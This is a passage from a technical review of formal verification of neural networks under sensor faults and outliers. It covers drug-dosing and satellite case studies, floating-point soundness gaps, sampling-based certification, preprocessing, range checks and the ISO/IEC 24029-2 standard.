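The tests covered three kinds of random noise, a slowly growing offset, scaling of the whole signal and missing data. The researchers chose the limits by the signal-to-noise ratio,

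10 · log₁₀(power of the signal / power of the disturbance).

The tests with noise and offsets went down to 35 decibels, where the root-mean-square size of the disturbance is about 1.8 percent of the signal's. The tests with scaling went down to 20 decibels, which corresponds to a change of 10 percent. The classifiers were never robust to disturbances larger than these.

Scaling the signal by more than 2 percent strongly affected the classification. Documented gain errors in aerospace reduce readings by 30 to 70 percent, far more than the networks can tolerate. With noise of only 0.5 percent of the signal's amplitude, Marabou found a histogram in the box for which the network raised an anomaly's urgency from the lowest level to the middle one. Robustness improved when the researchers counted only whether the network still detected an anomaly, regardless of urgency.

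Missing data was the only disturbance comparable in size to a serious fault. Removing up to half the readings made little difference for most classes. The study uses only plots to show what share of the series was proved robust, and it doesn't report Marabou's running times. It also doesn't test spikes or stuck sensors.

In a separate analysis, the researchers looked for conditions that guarantee a particular label for every histogram that meets them, rather than starting from individual recordings. A histogram was certain to be labeled with the lowest urgency level of one anomaly if every bin stayed below a set limit and the sum of the bin values, each multiplied by its position, was between 1.32 and 1.83. About 11 percent of the recorded histograms in this class did not meet these conditions.

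A satellite could check such conditions during operation with very little computation. The conditions guarantee which label the network assigns, but the label would still be wrong if an outlier moved a histogram into another class's region. The researchers found suitable conditions for three of the four classes in one network and for none in the other.

### Antibiotic doses

The drug-dosing study checks much wider ranges. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs, and five features with the following permitted ranges:

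| Feature | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Drug concentration | 0 to the safety limit C_safe |
| Body temperature | 36.5 to 40 °C |
| White blood cells | 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre |
| Age | 18 to 89 years |
| Weight | 50 to 100 kg |

All five can vary at once over these ranges. The safety property relies on a simple model in which the body absorbs a dose at rate k_a and eliminates it at rate k_e. The concentration from one dose then peaks at time

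t* = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e).

At that time, a dose D has raised the concentration by kD, where

k = k_a/(V_d(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e t*) − e^(−k_a t*))

and V_d is the volume in which the drug spreads. If c is the current concentration and f(x) the dose that the network chooses, the dose is safe when

c + k · f(x) ≤ C_safe.

For a given patient, k is a constant, so the condition is linear and Marabou can check it over the whole box. A separate proof in Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, extends the result to any number of doses. By the time of the next dose, the drug level from all earlier doses is falling, so the same condition limits the new peak. The same argument applies to every later dose.

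The Rocq proof covers all patients in the model, but Marabou needs fixed values for k_a, k_e and V_d and must be rerun when they change. Sirman and colleagues also had to split the property in two because Marabou doesn't support strict inequalities. For concentrations within 1 percent of the limit, they require the dose to be so small that it counts as zero. They present a network that meets the specification, but don't report running times or the number of failed attempts or counterexamples.

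They also didn't evaluate how well the network treats patients. A network that hardly ever gave any drug could satisfy the safety condition too.

These ranges are wide compared with the few percent in the other studies, but they are the normal ranges for these patients. If the recorded weights are spread evenly between 50 and 100 kg, their standard deviation is about 14 kg. A spike 7.5 standard deviations above the middle would then be a recorded weight of about 183 kg, which the proof doesn't cover. It also doesn't cover a temperature mistakenly entered in Fahrenheit, such as 98.6.

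A range check in front of the network could reject both values. The proof helps with errors that pass the check, because the safety condition holds for every combination of temperature, white cell count, age and weight in the box. A wrong value for any of these four features therefore can't cause an overdose, provided that it lies within the permitted range and the constants for the patient are correct. A wrong weight could still do harm if someone also used it to calculate V_d.

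The proof does not protect against a wrong reported concentration, because the condition uses c both as the network's input and as the true amount in the blood. Suppose the limit is 20 and the true concentration is 18, but the laboratory reports 5. A dose that adds 15 satisfies the condition for the reported value but raises the true concentration to 33. To cover this error, the query needs separate variables for the reported and true concentrations, and a bound on the difference between them. Without that bound, the true concentration could already be 20 for any reported value, so the only safe dose would be zero.

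### Forecast errors under large faults

SensorFault-Bench applies faults of realistic size, but it measures average errors and proves nothing about individual inputs. Windmann and colleagues tested forecasts of air quality, wind power, transformer readings and road traffic made from 96 hours of data. Most of the faults affect up to half of the continuous features. For each fault, they drew the severity uniformly between zero and the strongest setting. They then divided the mean squared error with the fault by the mean squared error without it.

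When the six learned models forecast a transformer's oil temperature six hours ahead, the worst fault multiplied their error by 5.6 to 6.2. For forecasts 96 hours ahead, the factor was only 1.4 to 1.8, but these forecasts were no more accurate under faults. Their error was already about six times as large with correct data, so a fault increased it less in relative terms.

Noise and gain errors reduced performance the most in these tests, although the spikes were much larger. A spike changes only one of the 96 readings in an affected feature, and the score is an average over 10,000 input windows. A model could therefore score well overall and still fail badly on a few windows, which are the cases verification is meant to find.

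Accuracy on correct data did not reliably predict robustness. The most accurate model for road traffic had the second-largest relative increase in error under faults. A popular method that rescales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation made the models more sensitive to faults on all four data sets. One likely reason is that an outlier distorts both statistics, as it does with the z-score, and so changes every other rescaled value in the window.

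Verification queries could use the benchmark's fault sizes directly. For the battery network, a query could let one reading move by 7.5 standard deviations in either direction while the other 149 stay fixed. ExactLine could settle such a query if it supports all the network's layers. None of the four verification studies reports a test of this kind.

The table compares the changes that each study examined. The last row contains measurements, not proofs.

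| Network | Size | What changes | Largest change | Method | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | convolutional, 150 inputs | one feature | 10% of its mean | star sets | 100 of 100 proved | 0.7 to 21 s per input |
| Engine life | convolutional, 510 inputs | one feature, all time steps | 1% or 5% of its mean (study inconsistent) | star sets | 8 of 100 proved | 108 s per input |
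| Aircraft stress | 330 ReLUs, 216 inputs | all features | 5% of each value | attack, bounds and exact solver | 552 to 558 of 1,000 proved, the rest violated | 17 to 320 s in total |
| Reaction wheels | two networks of 10 ReLUs | sensor series, before processing | noise about 1.8% of signal, scaling 10%, half the data missing | Marabou on a sampled box | shares shown only in plots | not reported |
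| Vancomycin dose | 192 hidden ReLUs, 5 inputs | all features | full normal range | Marabou and Rocq | safety condition proved | not reported |
| Oil temperature, 6 hours ahead | six learned models | up to half the features for most faults | spikes of 7.5 SD, gain reduced by 75% | measurement | squared error up to 6.2 times as large | not reported |

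## What a proof guarantees and where it stops

An UNSAT answer applies to one network, one set of permitted inputs and one output condition. The running example is the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.9 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with the reference input (1, 0), whose output is 1, and a tolerance of 1.4. UNSAT for the range from −1 to 5 means that no real number x₁ in that range, combined with x₂ = 0, takes the output below −0.4 or above 2.4. The proof still holds after narrowing the range or raising the tolerance, but retraining the network, widening the range or lowering the tolerance requires a new proof.

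A solver also returns UNSAT if the set of permitted inputs is empty, because there is then no input that could violate the property. The set can be empty when a user swaps a lower and an upper limit or adds linear conditions that contradict each other. To rule this out, the user can run the query again without the output condition and check that the solver returns SAT.

### One reference input and many

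The proof around (1, 0) doesn't cover the record (1, 1). The output there is 2, and it falls to 0 when x₁ drops to −1, a change that exceeds the tolerance of 1.4. Global stability would cover every record, but it is much harder to prove and often too strict.

A cheaper option is to draw many records at random and run a local query for each. If a share p of all records were unstable, the chance that n random records all turn out stable would be

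(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of records were unstable, the chance that a random sample of 299 would contain none of them is just under 5 percent. An engineer who proves all 299 stable can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of records are unstable, but any timeout must count as a failure. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes 2,995 proofs with no failures.

Statements of this form are "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the 95 percent and "approximately" to the 1 percent. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the idea to certify a network when its estimated robustness risk is below a user-set threshold. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample an ε-net, a set containing at least one point from every region of probability at least ε in a chosen family,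 and run a local robustness check on each point. One sample can therefore support statements about many regions. The required sample size does not depend on the number of features or classes, or on how the network learned, so the method can be used on networks too large for a complete global proof.

Sampling suits outlier queries because the sample consists of ordinary records and each query adds the extreme values. But the certificate holds only for records from the same source as the sample. If a hospital starts to admit children, the old sample provides little evidence about them. The unstable 1 percent may also consist entirely of one rare group of patients, in which case the network fails for everyone in that group.

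### Rounding and overflow

Solvers work with real numbers, while deployed networks usually use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) gives 2²⁴ again. As Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both.

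An outlier can cause the same error inside a network. Suppose the output weight in the running example is −1 instead of −0.9. In real arithmetic, the output is exactly 2 for every x₁ above 2. With (3, 0) as the reference input and a tolerance of 1.4, outputs from 0.6 to 3.4 count as stable. For x₁ from 1 to 100,000,000, the true output stays between 1 and 2, so the correct answer is UNSAT. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. At x₁ = 100,000,000, the second neuron's sum should be 99,999,998 but rounds to 100,000,000. Both neurons return the same value, so the deployed network outputs 0, which is outside the stable range.

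Few sensors report such extreme values, but scaling can produce them when a feature hardly varied in the training data. If the feature had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.00001, standardisation turns a faulty reading of 1,000 into 99.9 million.

Values can also exceed the largest number the format can hold, which is 65,504 in the 16-bit format. If x₁ and x₂ are both 40,000, their sum overflows to infinity, both neurons return infinity, and the output is infinity minus infinity, which gives the special value NaN ("not a number"). Ordering comparisons with NaN are false, so an alarm that should go off when the output exceeds 2.4 does not go off. *TorchLean* (2026) lists overflow, infinities and NaNs among the effects missing from most verification methods.

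Szász and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit the gap. They added neurons to a digit classifier that detect how the computer carries out a sum and change the network's answers accordingly. One version, which detects numerical precision, was 98.11 percent accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, which detects the order of addition, was 0.11 percent accurate on single images and 98.11 percent accurate on batches of ten when run on a graphics processor with PyTorch. None of the eight verifiers they tested, which did not include Marabou, reliably detected the precision-based version or the hardest of the three order-based versions, though the latter never changed the network's answers in the environments they tried.

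These networks were sabotaged on purpose, but in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also looked at ordinary ones, using a fast robustness check. The check relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the winning class's lead over another class can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is greater than Lε, no input within distance ε can change the label. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) had already found that earlier implementations could issue false certificates, and had built a version that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of its code.

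Even that version can be wrong about a network that rounds its calculations. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice, and a search at the usual radii found none. Murray then added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but 24 of the classifier's 9,549 certificates were now false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for clothing images (2.5 percent of those issued) and 370 for colour photographs (7.9 percent). An outlier could have a similar effect, because it sends large numbers through layers where small differences determine the output.

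Murray's solution is to subtract a bound on the rounding errors:

lead − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ covers rounding at the recorded input and E₂ covers rounding at any other permitted input. The method also checks layer by layer that no value can overflow. The error model holds for any order of addition, which matters because the order can change with the hardware or the batch size.

The table shows the share of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the bounds.

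| Task | Ignoring the network's rounding | Including rounding | Including rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Particle physics, 28 features | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The size of the rounding allowance relative to Lε depends on how large the inputs are compared with the radius of permitted change. For the 62-class task, a typical input was 35 times the radius, and the average rounding allowance was 8 percent of the average Lε. For the photographs, a typical input was 207 times the radius, and the rounding allowance was larger than Lε.

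The same correction can work for an outlier query. If the rounding error is at most E₁ at the reference input and at most E₂ anywhere in the permitted range, proving stability in real arithmetic with a tolerance of c − E₁ − E₂ guarantees that the deployed network stays within c. In the original running example with x₁ up to 5, the highest output is 2.3 and the limit is 2.4. This margin of 0.1 is far larger than the 32-bit rounding errors, which are around a millionth. With a range up to 100 million, the error bounds would use up the whole tolerance, which would show that the range is too wide for the format.

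Szász and colleagues suggest another approach for systems that always calculate in the same way. If the verifier propagates bounds using the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed network, the bounds cover the network's output. This requires fixing the hardware, software and batch size, which is more realistic for an aircraft computer than for a cloud service.

### What a proof checker adds

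A solver rounds its own calculations too, and a separate proof checker can catch the resulting mistakes. Isac and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, the checker rejected the proofs for two of PICID's UNSAT answers. More than 99 percent of PICID's proofs were valid.

The checker starts from equations and bounds over the real numbers. It can confirm that these contradict each other, but it can't detect a mistyped sensor limit or a rounding error in the deployed network. It also can't check what happened before the solver received the network. Developers commonly train a network in PyTorch, export it to an ONNX file and give that file to the verifier. *TorchLean* warns that each conversion can change the network's meaning, and instead uses one representation, defined in the proof assistant Lean, for both running and verifying the network.

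Users of ordinary tools can at least run the deployed program and the exported file on the same few thousand inputs and compare the outputs. These inputs should include both ends of every free feature's range, where rounding and overflow are most likely to differ. The test can reveal a wrong weight or a missing layer, but it doesn't prove that the two versions agree on every input.

### Preprocessing outside the proof

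Other code usually processes the sensor's readings before they reach the network, converting units, filling in missing values and scaling each feature. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls the resulting difference between real-world quantities and the network's numbers the embedding gap. In one of its examples, a yes-or-no answer is stored as 1.0 or 0.0. A solver that treats this feature as a real number might return 0.5 as a counterexample, which corresponds to no possible answer.

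A proof about a network's inputs may not cover a fault in the raw readings, because some systems first scale each window of readings by its own mean and standard deviation. In the window 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14 and 13, a reading of 12 becomes 0.32. If the last reading is 100 instead of 13, the same 12 becomes −0.29. The one faulty reading changes all ten network inputs, so a query that lets only one input vary doesn't cover the fault.

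Scaling with fixed constants is easy to include in a query because it only subtracts and multiplies. The user can add it as an extra layer in front of the network and state the limits in the sensor's own units. Replacing an impossible reading with a fixed value, such as the median, creates a separate case in which the input is that value. Scaling by window is harder because it divides by a number that depends on the readings. The user can calculate the lowest and highest value each scaled input can take and verify the network over the resulting box. This method is sound, but the box may be too large for the proof to succeed.

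In the whole argument, a solver first proves a property of the network, a second proof translates it into a property of the real-world quantities, and a third extends it to the program that uses the network. The vancomycin study followed this pattern, using Marabou for the first step and Rocq for the argument about repeated doses.

### When the output should change

A stable network can still be wrong. If an infusion rate really rises from 6.8 to 68 millilitres an hour, the output should change, but a stability proof guarantees that it will change by no more than the tolerance.

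The international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023) separately defines stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, and sensitivity, the extent to which it varies. The notes in the 2022 draft are clearer. They say that stability means not responding when the change is noise, and sensitivity means responding when the change is informative.

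Hospital models can be too insensitive to extreme values. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict whether a patient will die, which should warn doctors when vital signs become highly abnormal. According to TechTarget, models trained only on patient data failed to recognise about 66 percent of the injuries that could lead to death in hospital, and gave no alert for very slow breathing or very low blood sugar. An outlier rule would flag these values, but a model that does not respond to them might easily pass a stability query on breathing rate.

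The solver can also check the opposite requirement, that certain extreme inputs always trigger an alarm. A query might search for an input with a breathing rate of 2 to 6 breaths a minute, other features within the range for intensive-care patients, and a risk score below the alarm threshold. UNSAT proves that no such input exists, so the alarm sounds for every input in those ranges. Specifying this property requires a doctor's judgement about which values always call for an alarm, but no reference output.

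The two requirements conflict where a value could be either an error or correct, as with the infusion rate of 68. More training won't help, because the network receives the same input in both cases. The system needs either more information, such as the previous reading or one from a second sensor, or a third possible output meaning "check this value", which can be allowed under both requirements.

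### Violations that an expert would accept

The opposite mistake is to count a reasonable change of output as a failure. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for image classifiers. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label for the changed image. In one example, a small change to a handwritten 0 made the network classify it as a 6, but both the original and the changed image looked a bit like a 6.

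A panel of nine other classifiers labelled the digits, and a panel of thirteen labelled the colour photographs, because checking thousands of images by hand was impractical. A label counted as acceptable if about 30 percent of the panel chose it. On one digit network, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the panel accepted 48 of 695 counterexamples, or 6.9 percent. A manual check found that the panel had wrongly accepted some counterexamples and wrongly rejected others, and correcting these mistakes brings the number to 79, or 11.4 percent. The paper gives 12.86 percent, which doesn't match its counts. For one network that classifies photographs, the corrected figure is 35 of 615, or 5.7 percent.

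Most of the violations were therefore real. The researchers also changed the query so that the solver looked only for labels the panel had not accepted for the original image. The number of images proved robust rose from 294 to 307, and a manual check found only 22 false positives among the remaining 682 counterexamples.

The rate could be much higher for outliers. A brightness change of 0.03 rarely alters what a picture shows, while a change in recorded weight from 70 to 150 kilograms should often alter a drug dose. An expert could review each counterexample, but writing the acceptable outputs into the query from the start is more efficient. For example, the permitted dose could lie between two straight lines that rise with the recorded weight, a constraint that a linear solver can handle.

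### Range checks, rejection and clipping

A proof for x₁ between −1 and 5 doesn't cover a reading of 100. The engineer can close this gap by making sure that the network never receives such a reading. One way is to reject any value outside the verified range. Another is to clip it, which means replacing it with the nearest limit:

clip(x) = l + max(0, x − l) − max(0, x − u).

This gives l for readings below l, u for readings above u, and the reading itself in between. The formula contains only two ReLUs, so a solver can verify the clipping together with the network.

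With clipping, the proof for −1 to 5 extends to every possible value of x₁, because the network only processes values in that range. The proof still applies to only one reference record. To cover every input the system receives, a proof has to hold over a whole region of normal operation, and a range check has to enforce the limits of that region for all features. The vancomycin proof meets these requirements if a range check guards all five features.

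A range check that rejects a reading when it is below l or above u will accept NaN, since both comparisons are false. A safer check accepts a reading only if it is at least l and at most u. The check must also use the same units as the proof and run after any step that could push a value out of range.

Clipping discards information. In the running example, readings of 5, 100 and 1,000,000 all produce an output of 2.3. A faulty reading from a broken sensor can then look high but normal, and any fault detector that runs after the clipping will miss it. Clipping also hides real extremes. With an upper limit of 40 °C, a patient's temperature of 42 °C becomes 40 °C. The system should therefore record the original value and raise a flag whenever it clips.

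Rejecting an out-of-range input makes the problem visible but leaves the system without an output. A dosing system can wait for a nurse to repeat the measurement, but an aircraft about to collide can't wait. Its designers need a fallback, such as simpler rules or the last valid reading, and the fallback needs its own safety argument. Neither rejection nor clipping helps with a false value inside the range, such as a drug concentration reported as 5 when it is 18.

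*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes rejecting inputs with a small robustness radius, the largest distance within which the label stays the same. The radius is measured from the received input, so the check doesn't need a nearby record from an earlier proof. In its experiments, correctly classified images had much larger radii than misclassified ones. On one digit network, rejecting inputs with a radius below 0.01 removed 75 percent of the misclassified images and only 3 percent of the correctly classified ones. Complete verification took 11 seconds per query on a network of about 100 neurons, and finding one radius takes several queries. A faster, incomplete method took less than a second per query and still separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones.

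This filter is a poor substitute for a range check for catching outliers. It rejects inputs close to a decision boundary, but the gap between class scores usually keeps growing as a feature becomes more extreme, so an absurd reading can have a very large robustness radius and pass. The filter works better as a second check on readings that are within range.

### Requirements in ISO/IEC 24029-2

ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard, sets out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a particular solver or tolerance. Its main requirement is that clearly defined attributes determine the domain, the set of inputs for which the network is intended. The robustness specification should put limits on those attributes. The standard also recommends that the training data represent the data expected in use.

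A stability criterion must define at least the input values, the output values and the expected stability property. It must apply to the whole domain, not just a test set. A fair comparison of two networks requires the same task, domain and objective for both. The standard recommends stability criteria for decisions such as classification and describes them as well suited to domains where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout.

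For an outlier query, this last condition excludes any part of a sensor's range where a true reading should change the decision. An engineer could therefore divide the range, using a stability property for values that can only be errors, a sensitivity property for values that require action, and a range check for values the proofs don't cover. The standard also covers deployment, operation and monitoring, including changes in robustness over time. For example, a replacement sensor with a wider range can produce readings that the original proof did not cover.
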